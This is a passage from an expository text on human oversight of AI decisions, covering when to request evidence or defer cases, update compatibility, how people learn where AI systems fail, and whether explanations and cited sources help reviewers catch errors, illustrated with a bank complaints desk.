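Without the document, the bank should approve if p is above 0.5 and refuse if it is below. Requesting the document is better than refusing when 100p − 10 > 0, which means p is above 0.1. It is better than approving when 100p − 10 > 200p − 100, which means p is below 0.9. The bank should therefore request the document only when p is between 0.1 and 0.9. At p = 0.5, the request raises the expected value from 0 to 40. At p = 0.95, the request lowers the expected value from 90 to 85, because the bank pays 10 to avoid a 5% chance of losing 100.

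These are the same limits as under Chow's rule with a loss of 0.1 for review. In both cases the loss from a mistake is ten times the loss from the check, and the check always gives the right answer.

Doctors use similar limits to decide when to order a test. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* attributes them to Pauker and Kassirer, who called the lower one the testing threshold and the upper one the test-treatment threshold. Below the lower limit, the doctor rules out the disease without testing, and above the upper one, treats without testing. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* states that tests "are only useful if the result is likely to influence patient management."

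Many receipts, like most medical tests, are not conclusive. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives formulas for the value of an imperfect test. Suppose the document supports 90% of valid claims and 10% of invalid ones, and p is the probability that a claim is valid. If p is below 0.5, the bank would otherwise reject the claim, and the document's value is 90p − 10(1 − p), or 100p − 10. After subtracting the cost of 10, the request is worthwhile only if p is above 0.2. For claims the bank would otherwise approve, the same calculation shows that the request is worthwhile only if p is below 0.8.

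The limits also depend on values that people have to choose. In the example, refusing a valid claim scores 0, the same as refusing an invalid one. If the bank considered refusing a valid claim as bad as paying an invalid one, and scored it −100, the conclusive document would be worth requesting from p = 0.05 upwards. The same problem arises in medicine, where *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on how to determine the probability at which to start treatment.

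A request can be worthwhile without changing anyone's estimate of p. *Proactive Service Agents* notes that an answer has no positive information value if it doesn't change the belief, what the system may do, or the value of its later actions. For example, a manager's permission to exceed the refund limit is not evidence about whether the claim is valid, but it may allow the bank to pay it.

Researchers can now test whether AI agents ask for the right facts. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) presents Ask2Decide, a benchmark in which an agent must make a plan while a human operator holds some of the relevant facts. Each task is an optimisation problem, so a program can calculate exactly how much each missing fact could improve the decision, and researchers don't have to rely on people's opinions of which questions were good. However, few complaints desks could describe their work precisely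 enough for this kind of calculation.

### When the reviewer should leave a case undecided

The same calculation applies when the reviewer defers a decision. Suppose she can wait for the payment processor's weekly corrections, which settle 40% of disputes and give no information about the rest. Waiting carries a loss of 5. A conclusive answer would be worth 100p if she would otherwise refuse the claim and 100(1 − p) if she would otherwise approve it. The expected benefit of waiting is 40% of that value, which exceeds the loss only when p is between 0.125 and 0.875.

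She could also pass the case to a senior colleague, who correctly decides 95% of valid claims and 95% of invalid ones, and whose time costs 20. The expected value is then 95p − 5(1 − p) − 20, or 100p − 25. Passing the case on is better than deciding now when p is between 0.25 and 0.75.

| Option | Cost | Pays when p is between | Net gain at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request a conclusive document | 10 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 40 |
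| Request a document that is 90% reliable | 10 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 30 |
| Pass to a senior colleague | 20 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 25 |
| Wait for the weekly corrections | 5 | 0.125 and 0.875 | 15 |

Waiting is the least burdensome option but has the smallest gain at p = 0.5, because it usually doesn't resolve the question. At p = 0.8, waiting is still worthwhile, but consulting the colleague is not. The 95% figure is an assumption. Experiments have tested how much second opinions help after a disagreement.

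The probability here should be the reviewer's own, after she has read the file, and the costs should be the bank's. If she has heard a recording that the system could not access, she may be right to defer a case that the system rated at 0.97. If her manager counts only the cases she closes each day, deferring is worse for her than for the bank, and she will probably do it too rarely.

### Asking people about part of a case

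Handing a case to a person loses information if the person then decides without the system's data. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, give an example with four equally likely diagnoses. The system has a patient's vital signs, which narrow the four down to two. The doctor has the patient's history, which narrows them down to a different two. Each is right half the time, so no rule for choosing between them can do better than 50%. If the doctor instead gives the history to the system, the two sources together identify the diagnosis every time.

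Pugnana and colleagues tried this on about 4,400 chest X-rays, each assessed for four conditions by at least three physicians. The system did no better than ordinary deferral when it received only a simulated verdict of healthy or not, but accuracy improved by up to about 5% when it received the proportion of physicians who had reported each condition. The largest gain came when the system sought human input on 90% of the images. The proportions also pooled the views of several physicians, which a single reviewer could not supply.

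Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, ask which parts of a case a person should assess. They used 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. They divided reviewing into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and whether the evidence supports the claims, and had a language model score every paper on each one. They aimed to predict the average score, from 1 to 10, that human reviewers had given each paper, with human answers on only a few aspects.

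Their rule for choosing aspects multiplies how much of the variation in human answers the model's scores fail to explain by how strongly that unexplained part predicts the final score. A large gap between the model's scores and people's is not enough, because a simple correction fixes a constant error, such as rating every paper's clarity two points too high. A person's answer adds a lot when the model gives almost every paper the same score for evidence.

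The table shows how far the predictions for GPT-5-mini were from the reviewers' average score.

| Basis for the prediction | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| The model gives the overall score directly | about 1.87 |
| A statistical formula applied to the model's ten aspect scores | about 0.70 |
| Human answers on all ten aspects | 0.481 |
| The model's scores plus human answers on three aspects | 0.475 |

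With three human answers, the other two language models also came within 0.013 points of the full human benchmark, and with two answers the predictions were already close to it. Choosing two or three aspects at random gave errors 0.08 to 0.17 points larger. Asking about the aspects where the model and people seemed most likely to disagree was also clearly worse.

The rule chose the same three criteria for every paper: evidence for the claims, originality and significance. A fixed checklist would therefore have done just as well, and versions of the rule that adapted to each paper did slightly worse. With a fixed checklist, reviewers would also know in advance what the system will ask. A complaints desk might similarly find it nearly always worth asking the reviewer whether the call log supports the customer's account, while leaving the system to check the dates.

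However, Tan and colleagues used another language model to extract the human answers from existing reviews, instead of asking reviewers directly. Those reviewers had read the whole paper and had also given the scores that the system was trying to predict. When the answers came from one reviewer and the target was the other reviewers' average, three answers still closed 89% to 95% of the gap between using the model's scores alone and adding all ten human answers. Tan and colleagues do not claim that the method saves time, because a reviewer may have to read the whole paper to answer three questions about it. Their study also measures agreement with past reviewers, who may have been wrong.

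The rule never chose ethics, which only 1.6% to 3.8% of the reviews discussed. Assessing a rarely discussed aspect does little to improve an average, even if that aspect matters greatly when it comes up. Tan and colleagues recommend that people always assess such aspects, whatever the rule selects. In their data, this took one extra question and barely changed the error.

### Unequal effects of abstention

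Handing over uncertain cases can also benefit some groups of people less than others. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested systems that abstain when their confidence is low, using five image and text datasets where models were known to rely on misleading cues. On all five, average accuracy on the remaining cases rose as the systems abstained more, but the groups did not benefit equally.

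When the system went from answering every case to answering half in a task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy on the worst-served group rose from 65% to 75%. Its accuracy on the next worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. In a task that involved identifying hair colour in photographs of faces, accuracy on the worst-served group fell.

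This happens when a system is confidently wrong about a group. Suppose a complaints system has learned to treat a lack of online activity as a sign of late payment. It wrongly refuses customers who pay at a branch, and because it gives those refusals a probability of 0.97, Chow's rule does not send them to the reviewer. She spends her time on uncertain cases from online customers, whose results improve.

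Jones and colleagues found that abstention improved accuracy for every group if they first trained the system to be about equally accurate across groups. That training requires a record of each person's group, which a bank may not have or may not be allowed to keep. Their results cover only the cases the systems answered, so people served badly by a system might still do well overall if it handed over most of their cases to a good reviewer.

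The reviewer may instead be the source of the unfairness. Madras and colleagues argue that a system should hand over fewer of a group's cases if the reviewer is more biased against that group than the system is. Chow's rule cannot make this adjustment because it does not depend on who receives the case. Learning to defer allows it only if the bank has a way to measure the bias other than the reviewer's past decisions.

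Tan and colleagues recommend a full human review of a random sample of cases, regardless of what the system selects. On the complaints desk, the reviewer would then see some of the confident refusals and might notice that they all went to customers who pay at a branch.

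## Experiments on learning where a system fails

A reviewer who sees enough of a system's mistakes may work out what they have in common. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested how well people do this, using a game set on an assembly line. Objects of various shapes, colours and sizes come down the line, and the player judges whether each one is defective. An AI system named Marvin recommends an answer. The player can accept it or press a "compute" button, which always gives the right answer.

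Accepting earns 4 cents if Marvin is right and loses 16 cents if Marvin is wrong, while computing earns nothing. Accepting therefore makes money on average only when Marvin has more than an 80% chance of being right. The player sees the result after every object.

The game assigns defects at random, so players cannot get better at spotting them. The only thing they can learn is when the AI system, Marvin, fails, which might be on every small circle and nothing else. Bansal and colleagues chose this design to separate learning about the system from skill at the task.

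The researchers hired 25 people for each version of the game through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. To remove people who weren't trying, they discarded the results of the worst-performing quarter, which left about 19 per version. This probably also removed some people who tried and failed to learn, so the results may overstate how well people learn.

On average, players moved closer to the best possible choices as the game went on, but learning could be gradual. Marvin failed on small circles, and one player first learned to override it on small red ones. She then lost money on small blue circles and learned to override those, but later accepted Marvin's answer on another small red one. It took her about 45 objects to start acting as if colour made no difference. A complaints reviewer might learn that her system mishandles double charges on credit cards, and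 need several more mistakes to realise that it mishandles them on debit cards too. Players can also generalise too far. A player who overrides Marvin on every small object avoids the losses but also gives up 4 cents on each small square.

### Simple and regular error boundaries

An error boundary is simple if it takes few conditions to describe. Bansal and colleagues compared a single rule, such as "Marvin fails on red squares", with a pair of rules, such as "Marvin fails on red squares and on small circles". Players earned more with the single rule. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because they had more possible rules to consider. However, with the number of features fixed, players earned more when an added condition made the rule more specific, for example if Marvin failed only on small red squares instead of all red squares.

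An error boundary is regular if the system always fails on one side of it and never on the other. The team tested one regular boundary and three irregular ones.

| Marvin's error rate on objects that fit the rule | Error rate on all other objects | Share of players choosing the best action |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Rose towards 100% |
| 85% | 0% | Rose towards 100% |
| 70% | 0% | Rose towards 100%, but players found it harder to know when to trust Marvin |
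| 85% | 15% | Stayed close to 50% |

Players could cope with a system that was sometimes right where they expected it to fail, but they made almost no progress when it also failed where they expected it to be right. The rule was harder to find in that case, but players also had less to gain from learning it, which may explain part of the result. If Marvin has a 15% error rate on objects outside the rule, accepting one earns an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents if Marvin never fails there.

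A system whose errors are predictable can be more useful than a more accurate one. If a system is right on 90% of objects and its errors follow no pattern, a player does best by accepting everything, which earns an average of 2 cents per object. If a second system is right on only 85%, but all its errors are on small circles, a player who has learned this earns an average of 3.4 cents. Bansal and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider giving up a little accuracy for errors that people can learn. This is harder to do with current language models, which audits have found to be inconsistent on similar inputs.

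### When an update moves the boundary

An update can make a system more accurate but leave its users with the wrong mental model of it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a system to predict which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then raises its accuracy from 95% to 98% with a new version that makes its errors on elderly patients. Nobody tells the doctor, so she keeps trusting the system on those patients.

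The team tested this with the same game. Players judged 150 objects, and halfway through, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For one group, the update introduced no new errors. For example, Marvin might go from failing on all blue squares to failing only on small blue ones. For a second group, the update introduced errors on objects the old version had handled correctly, and for a third, the rule stayed the same.

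Players whose update introduced no new errors earned more than those who had no update. Players whose update introduced new errors earned less than those who had no update, even though their version of Marvin was more accurate. Their performance fell after the update, then levelled off as they learned the new rule.

Bansal and colleagues measure this kind of version consistency with a compatibility score. The score is the share of cases the old system got right that the new system also gets right. A score of 1 means the new system makes no new errors.

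Suppose the old system is right on 80 of 100 cases, and the new one is right on 90 but wrong on 8 that the old one got right.

| | New system right | New system wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Old system wrong | 18 | 2 | 20 |

The compatibility score is 72/80, or 0.9. A player who has learned the old boundary perfectly accepts the old system's 80 right answers, computes the other 20 herself and earns $3.20. If she does the same after the update, she gains 4 cents on each of 72 cases and loses 16 cents on each of 8, for a total of $1.60.

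| Player's behaviour | Earnings on 100 cases |
|---|---|
| Old system, knows its boundary | $3.20 |
| New system, still uses the old boundary | $1.60 |
| New system, accepts everything | $2.00 |
| New system, has learned its boundary | $3.60 |

After the update, she would do better to ignore what she knows and accept everything. Each new error reduces her earnings by 20 cents, because she loses 16 cents instead of gaining 4. At a score of 0.8, she would earn nothing.

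The update eventually pays off if she relearns where the system fails, but making up the initial loss can take a long time. Until she relearns, she earns $1.60 less per 100 cases than with the old system, and afterwards she earns only $0.40 more. If she takes 100 cases to notice and learn the new boundary, she needs another 400 to make up the loss. A bank that updates its complaints system every month might never recover its losses.

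If the reviewer always decides handwritten complaints herself, it does no harm when the new version misreads more of them. Bansal and colleagues call an update locally compatible if it introduces no new errors on the cases where a particular user trusts the system. A developer with thousands of users can't track what each of them trusts, so the score counts new errors on all cases.

### Training an update to avoid new errors

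Ordinary training does little to preserve compatibility. Bansal and colleagues trained one prediction system on 200 examples and another on 5,000, then compared the two across three kinds of records and two standard types of system, averaging over 500 runs. The second system ranked cases by risk more accurately every time, but the compatibility scores were low.

| What the system predicted | Score with logistic regression | Score with a neural network |
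|---|---|---|
| Whether an offender would commit another crime | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Whether a borrower would fail to repay | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Whether a patient would die in hospital | 0.40 | 0.76 |

With logistic regression, the new hospital system was wrong on 60% of the cases that the old one had got right. The increase from 200 examples to 5,000 was large, so smaller updates might introduce fewer of these errors.

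Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, proposed a remedy. Training normally minimises a loss L, which is large when the system gives the right answer a low probability. They add a second term, which they call dissonance:

L_c = L + λ·D

D equals L for a case the old system got right and zero for any other case. The developer chooses λ, which sets how heavily training penalises new errors. With λ = 0, training ignores the old system. With λ = 1, an error on a case the old system got right counts twice as much as an equally bad error elsewhere, and with λ = 3 it counts four times as much.

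They also tried training the new system to imitate the old one's probabilities. One version passes on the old system's mistakes as well as its successes, so another imitates the old system only where it was right.

The loss of accuracy depends on how much compatibility the developer wants. In the tests on the three kinds of records, the first improvements in compatibility generally reduced predictive performance only slightly. Getting close to full compatibility reduced it much more, because the new system could then use less of what it had learned from the extra data.

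How large λ should be depends on how quickly users relearn. For a player who never relearns, a new error costs 20 cents, while a corrected old error is worth nothing because she still presses "compute" on those cases. A player who learns the new boundary at once earns 4 cents from every right answer, whether or not the old system also got it right, so she has no reason to want a penalty. A bank with high staff turnover might care less about compatibility than one whose reviewers have used the same system for years.

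### Updates to language models

Later research has found the same problem in language models. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems. Five of the updates were between versions of similar ability and raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. In one set of 164 programming problems, the old versions had solved 43 to 125. After each of these five updates, the new version failed 10 to 17 of the problems the old one had solved, so none of the updates had a compatibility score above 0.92.

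The new errors weren't confined to hard questions. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, one old version correctly chose the blue whale, but its successor chose the howler monkey. Sheng and Lu had the models always pick the most probable next word, so random variation between runs does not explain such changes.

They also looked for a warning sign that would help a reviewer find the answers an update had broken. On multiple-choice questions, the new version's confidence was a good guide when the researchers already knew that the old answer was right. It scored 0.82 to 0.85 on one test, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing, but only 0.59 to 0.63 without that knowledge, which a bank would not normally have. Other signs worked better for programming, but none worked everywhere. Sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old version produced a clear net gain in only one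 of three examples, because it also undid some of the new version's improvements.

The prompt also affects how many new errors a model update introduces. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 made 4.8% of judgements worse with one prompt and 11.5% worse with another that used a detailed rubric. A bank could therefore see more new errors after an update than another customer of the same provider using a different prompt.

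Most banks rent their language models, so they cannot add a penalty to the training, and they may not control when a model is updated. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers may change a hosted model without changing the address customers use to reach it, and that overall accuracy can hide the resulting errors. A bank can still run a few hundred settled complaints through both versions and calculate the compatibility score for each kind of complaint. Even with an overall score of 0.97, reviewers could miss most of the new errors if those errors are on double charges, which they have stopped checking.

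### Whether people notice an update

Reviewers would be safer if they could tell from a system's behaviour that it had changed. *What Lies Beneath* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025) tested whether people can do this. In the experiment, 252 people each did eight searches for matching faces among portraits from the American Civil War. For each search, a program chose at random between an old and a new face-recognition model, and participants then said whether they thought the model was the same as in the previous search.

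Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed 48.87% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They reported a change in 57% of the cases where the model had changed, and in 62% of the cases where it had not. The old model returned an average of 378 possible matches and the new one 20, and participants could see these numbers side by side. They based their answers mostly on how accurate each search had seemed.

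The task was hard because almost every search used a different portrait, so a change in the results could come from either the portrait or the model. A reviewer who has used one version for a year has a better basis for comparison, although the complaints she reviews also differ. In a second study, ten regular users of a photo-identification website could switch between the two models and kept diaries for two weeks. They knew which model they were using but still formed conflicting theories about how the models differed.

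Announcing an update is of limited help. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept their trust in a system after an update had made it worse, and other research in which simply mentioning an update helped to restore trust after failures. Restored trust doesn't help a reviewer if the new version deserves less trust, so she needs to know which kinds of complaint it gets wrong.

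### Errors on easy and hard tasks

The red squares in the assembly-line game have no meaning, so players start without expectations about where Marvin will fail. People do have expectations about real AI systems. For example, they expect a system that can do hard tasks to do easy ones too, but current systems often fail at the easy ones. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such failures discourage people from relying on a system.

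In one experiment, 577 US adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from written instructions. The simplest diagrams had three boxes in a row, and the most complex had seven boxes and a fork or similar complication. Each participant saw one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with instructions they wrote themselves. Each success earned 50 cents. For each diagram the experimenters drew a random price, and a participant whose bid was at least that high paid the price and used the tool. Participants therefore did best by bidding exactly what they thought the chance was worth. The last column below shows what the chance would be worth on average if the tool succeeded as often as in the demonstration.

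| Failures seen out of ten | Average bid | Value at the demonstrated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

More failures lowered the bids, as expected, but only by 6 cents, although the value fell by 20 cents. Participants may have doubted their own ability to write the instructions, which would lower all the bids.

Average bids were $0.23 after failures on easy diagrams and $0.25 after failures on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues designed the experiment to detect differences of about 5 cents, so it does not rule out a smaller effect. Participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI did bid less after five easy failures than after five hard ones, which suggests that easy failures matter to some people, but the team had not planned this comparison in advance. Across all participants,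 the type of failure also had a significant effect on how useful they expected AI to be.

Anthis and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing between alignment and clarity. A pattern of errors is aligned if it matches what the user already expected. It is clear if the user can be confident about what the system can and can't do. Alignment makes clarity easier because the user needs fewer examples, but people can also learn an unexpected pattern if it is easy to notice. In the experiment, both patterns followed the complexity of the diagrams, which participants saw in order, so both were probably about equally clear.

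This fits the results of the assembly-line game. Players had no reason to expect failures on red squares, but they learned the pattern when it was regular. On the complaints desk, a system that reads terrible handwriting perfectly but cannot add up three fees would be easy to work with, even though it is strange, because the reviewer could check the sums.

The distinction is still a hypothesis, since Anthis and colleagues came up with it after seeing the results. They propose testing it by linking errors to something people rarely notice, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels, or by making errors random. They expect either change to reduce reliance more than errors on easy tasks do. The average bid is also a limited measure. Someone who bids 25 cents on every diagram has the same average as someone who bids 45 cents on half of them and 5 cents on the rest, but only the second person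 may have learned where the tool fails.

*Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026), a human-factors study, also addresses patterns of error. It argues that a team's performance depends on the system's accuracy and on whether people detect errors and understand how the system behaves. It notes that little earlier research had compared different error patterns.

### Wrong mental models in StarCraft

Expectations caused more trouble in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021), a study with experienced players of the strategy game StarCraft 2. The players defended a base with two groups of marines and could command both or hand one over to an AI system. The researchers had designed the system to fail in about a third of the attacks. One version stopped shooting whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

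Participants had played StarCraft 2 for 50 to 100 hours and were used to commercial games, where the AI rarely fails so badly. After a few failures, some called the system terrible and were reluctant to use it at all. Others explained its behaviour in human terms, saying it was "scared of the big enemies". Some understood the correct explanation and still rejected it, because no human would fail that way.

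The researchers then taught participants how the system worked. An experimenter showed them recorded games that contrasted good and bad play, and had them read explanations aloud and reflect on them. Their mental models and scores improved, and the researchers found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations. Participants became better at choosing when to use the system. Many also learned to prevent the failure by positioning their own marines to draw enemies out of the bottom left. A complaints reviewer could do something similar by typing in a summary of a phone call before asking for a recommendation.

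The rule about odd numbers was unexpected and hard to notice, so the study cannot separate the effects of alignment and clarity. But the results suggest that a reviewer with strong expectations may need much more than a one-line explanation beside each recommendation.

A system's behaviour must also follow a pattern before anyone can explain it. Druce and colleagues had earlier trained a system to play Amidar, an arcade game, in which it seemed to dodge enemies skilfully. When they made small changes, such as removing an enemy or marking part of the board as already visited, its score collapsed. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations but reacted so inconsistently to similar ones that the researchers could not produce sensible explanations. They suggest that a simpler, more consistent system may make a better partner than a more capable one, although they did not compare the two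 directly.

### From the assembly line to the complaints desk

After every object, players in the assembly-line game learn whether Marvin was right, but a complaints reviewer usually has to wait for a customer to appeal. Suppose the system wrongly refuses four complaints about double charges a week, she approves every refusal, and one in ten of the customers appeals. She will hear of one mistake about every two and a half weeks. The customers who appeal may also be unusual, for example in keeping better records, so she could learn the wrong pattern from them.

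A more accurate system also gives people fewer mistakes to learn from. At 80% accuracy, Marvin makes about 30 errors in 150 objects. A system that is right 98% of the time would take 1,500 cases to make as many, and it might be updated before then.

The game also leaves out expertise. An experienced reviewer can sometimes see from the file that a refusal is wrong, or notice a contradiction in the system's answer, without knowing where the system usually fails. She could therefore depend less on a mental model than the players did. But most of the mistakes she has seen were made by people, and her experience could mislead her as it misled the StarCraft players. We can't tell from the game which effect is stronger.

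Checking is also simpler in the game, where the "compute" button always works. A reviewer who investigates a complaint takes time and may still get it wrong. Complaints have far more features than coloured shapes, and if extra features make learning harder, as they did in the game, reviewers will struggle to find patterns that players would have found easily. A bank also cannot discard the results of the worst-performing quarter of its reviewers.

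The comparisons between versions of the game are more likely to carry over than the learning rates, since irregular errors and unannounced changes should be at least as hard to learn from when feedback is scarce. The random checks that Tan and colleagues recommend could supply some of the missing feedback if a second person did them and the reviewer heard the results. Bansal and colleagues suggest giving users a scratchpad that summarises the failures seen so far, which might let them cope with a more complex boundary. A complaints team could share one scratchpad and start a new page for each version of the system.

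## Experiments on evidence and conflicting answers

A reviewer who doesn't know where a system usually fails may still catch an error if something on her screen points to it, such as a link to a record that contradicts the recommendation or a second answer that differs from the first. Experimenters have tested whether such links, second answers and written explanations each help people catch errors.

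### Explanations and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 US adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", which was presented as a prototype language model. The researchers had prepared the answers in advance with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity, and half the answers each participant saw were wrong. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with links to three web pages, some with both and some with neither.

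The questions were deliberately hard. In a pilot, people did worse than chance on all of them, so the wrong answers often looked more plausible than the right ones. The last two columns below are calculated from the results, and the final one assumes that people's reactions to right and wrong answers would not change if Theta were more accurate.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Correct decisions if Theta is right half the time | Correct decisions if Theta is right 90% of the time |
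|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations alone raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong ones by 4.6 points. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10 points. Adding an explanation to the sources brought agreement with wrong answers back up to 76.9%, reversing most of that drop.

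The best display therefore depends on the system's accuracy. Sources alone do best if the system is wrong half the time, while an explanation with sources does best if it is right 90% of the time, even though people would still accept more than three quarters of its wrong answers. A bank that looked only at overall accuracy might think explanations were helping its reviewers catch errors, when they were mostly making the reviewers agree with the system more.

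Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. Opening a link is a small evidence request, and participants who made one spent about a minute longer on the question. When Theta was wrong, they gave the right answer 37% of the time and accepted the wrong one the other 63%. When they left the links unopened, they were right 24% of the time. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

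Links can also affect people who don't open them. Participants wrote that sources made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had gone against Theta because an answer had none. This did little harm in the experiment, where the pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. But a complaints system could gain the same credibility by attaching an irrelevant payment record to every refusal.

Asking the system to say more may not help either. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then had them try again using follow-up prompts, such as a request to explain step by step. Participants changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 tasks, but became more confident in 19.

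### Contradictions as a warning

In the main experiment, Kim and colleagues found that 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of the 12 for right answers did. In one, the answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations given were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half.

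Participants agreed with about 73% of wrong answers that had no explanation, 83.3% of those with a consistent explanation, and 69.7% of those with a contradictory one. A contradiction thus roughly cancelled the extra persuasion from an explanation, but participants still accepted most of these wrong answers.

Three explanations are a very small sample. Each belonged to a particular question, so people may have found those three wrong answers less plausible regardless of the explanations. ChatGPT wrote the explanations in summer 2024, after the researchers told it which answer to defend. Newer models may contradict themselves less often, which would make their mistakes harder to spot.

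Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, tested contradictions more directly by adding them to explanations for both right and wrong answers, using the same questions and 604 new participants. Agreement fell from 85% with consistent explanations to 62% with contradictory ones. Participants also took 20 seconds longer when explanations were contradictory and wanted to ask a follow-up question about twice as often. But their accuracy was 45% either way.

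Accuracy stayed the same because contradictions were equally common in right and wrong answers. People noticed them and became suspicious, but this led them to reject about as many right answers as wrong ones. Participants who had watched a video presenting language models as machines before the task accepted even fewer of the contradictory answers (57%).

A contradiction is a useful warning only if it occurs more often in wrong answers than in right ones. Suppose a complaints system is wrong on 10 of every 100 complaints, and a quarter of its explanations for wrong recommendations contain a contradiction, as in the first experiment. If its explanations for right recommendations never contain one, any contradiction proves that the recommendation is wrong. If 5% of them contain one, a recommendation with a contradictory explanation has about a 36% chance of being wrong. That is still more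 than three times the system's overall error rate, so the reviewer should check the recommendation.

A reviewer learns much less from a consistent explanation than from a contradictory one. Even if only wrong recommendations ever had contradictory explanations, about 8% of the recommendations with consistent explanations would be wrong, compared with 10% overall.

### Citing the case file

On a complaints desk, the useful sources are in the customer's file. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested a system that cites similar files. When a company sues someone over a debt and the person doesn't respond, a court can rule for the company by default. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County reviews as many as 30,000 requests for these rulings a year. Its attorneys spend about four minutes on each, although a file averages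 55 pages.

Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the company should have corrected first.

The Default Assistant checks each legal requirement separately. For example, the company must show when the debtor last paid and must have sued within four years of that date. The assistant first retrieves the pages that seem relevant, and a language model picks out quotations and tables from them. A program then looks for each passage in the original file, replaces the model's version with the exact text, and discards any passage it cannot find. After this check, the model writes a recommendation, "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with an explanation that cites the remaining passages. The reviewer can open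 the original page with the passage highlighted.

This order prevents the model from citing a passage that does not exist, but the model can still misread a real passage or overlook a more important one.

In the trial, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training and then reviewed up to 12 cases each. The researchers randomly chose which students had the assistant. On average, the assistant raised accuracy on a requirement by 5.3 percentage points (6% in relative terms) and cut the time spent on it by 12.8 seconds (about 26%). The table shows some of the requirements.

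| Requirement | Accuracy without the assistant | Accuracy with it | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the company sued in time | 78% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance when the original lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 92% | 31% |
| Chain of companies that have owned the debt | 88% | 93% | 18% |
| Whether the request matches the original complaint | 90% | 91% | 24% |

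The accuracy gains for the first three requirements were statistically significant. All three involve searching many pages for a particular fact that is quick to check once the assistant has pointed to it. Late-fee complaints may be similar, since a reviewer can confirm a payment date much faster than she can find it in two years of statements.

Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. However, when the assistant was wrong, they tended to get slightly fewer cases right than students working without it, so some of the wrong advice misled people who would otherwise have decided correctly. Worledge and colleagues counted these cases separately for each requirement, and the numbers were small. The benefit from following correct advice outweighed the harm.

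Citations may be less useful when the problem is something missing from the file. A quotation can show that a document contains a date, but to confirm that a date is missing, the reviewer has to search the whole file herself. In the six reviews where the company had not properly proved who had owned the debt, students caught the defect half the time, with or without the assistant, but six reviews are too few to show whether the assistant could have helped.

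The trial does not show how much of the benefit came from the citations, because no group used the assistant without them. It also allowed ten minutes per case, more than twice what the court's attorneys have. An attorney with four minutes might depend on the assistant more and open the original pages less. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study at the court.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, tested highlighted evidence and written reasoning separately. Written reasoning made people more likely to follow the AI's wrong suggestions, while highlighting the relevant text had no notable effect. Expertise helped only modestly. When participants saw only the AI's label and it was wrong, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and online workers about 76%.

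### Several answers at once

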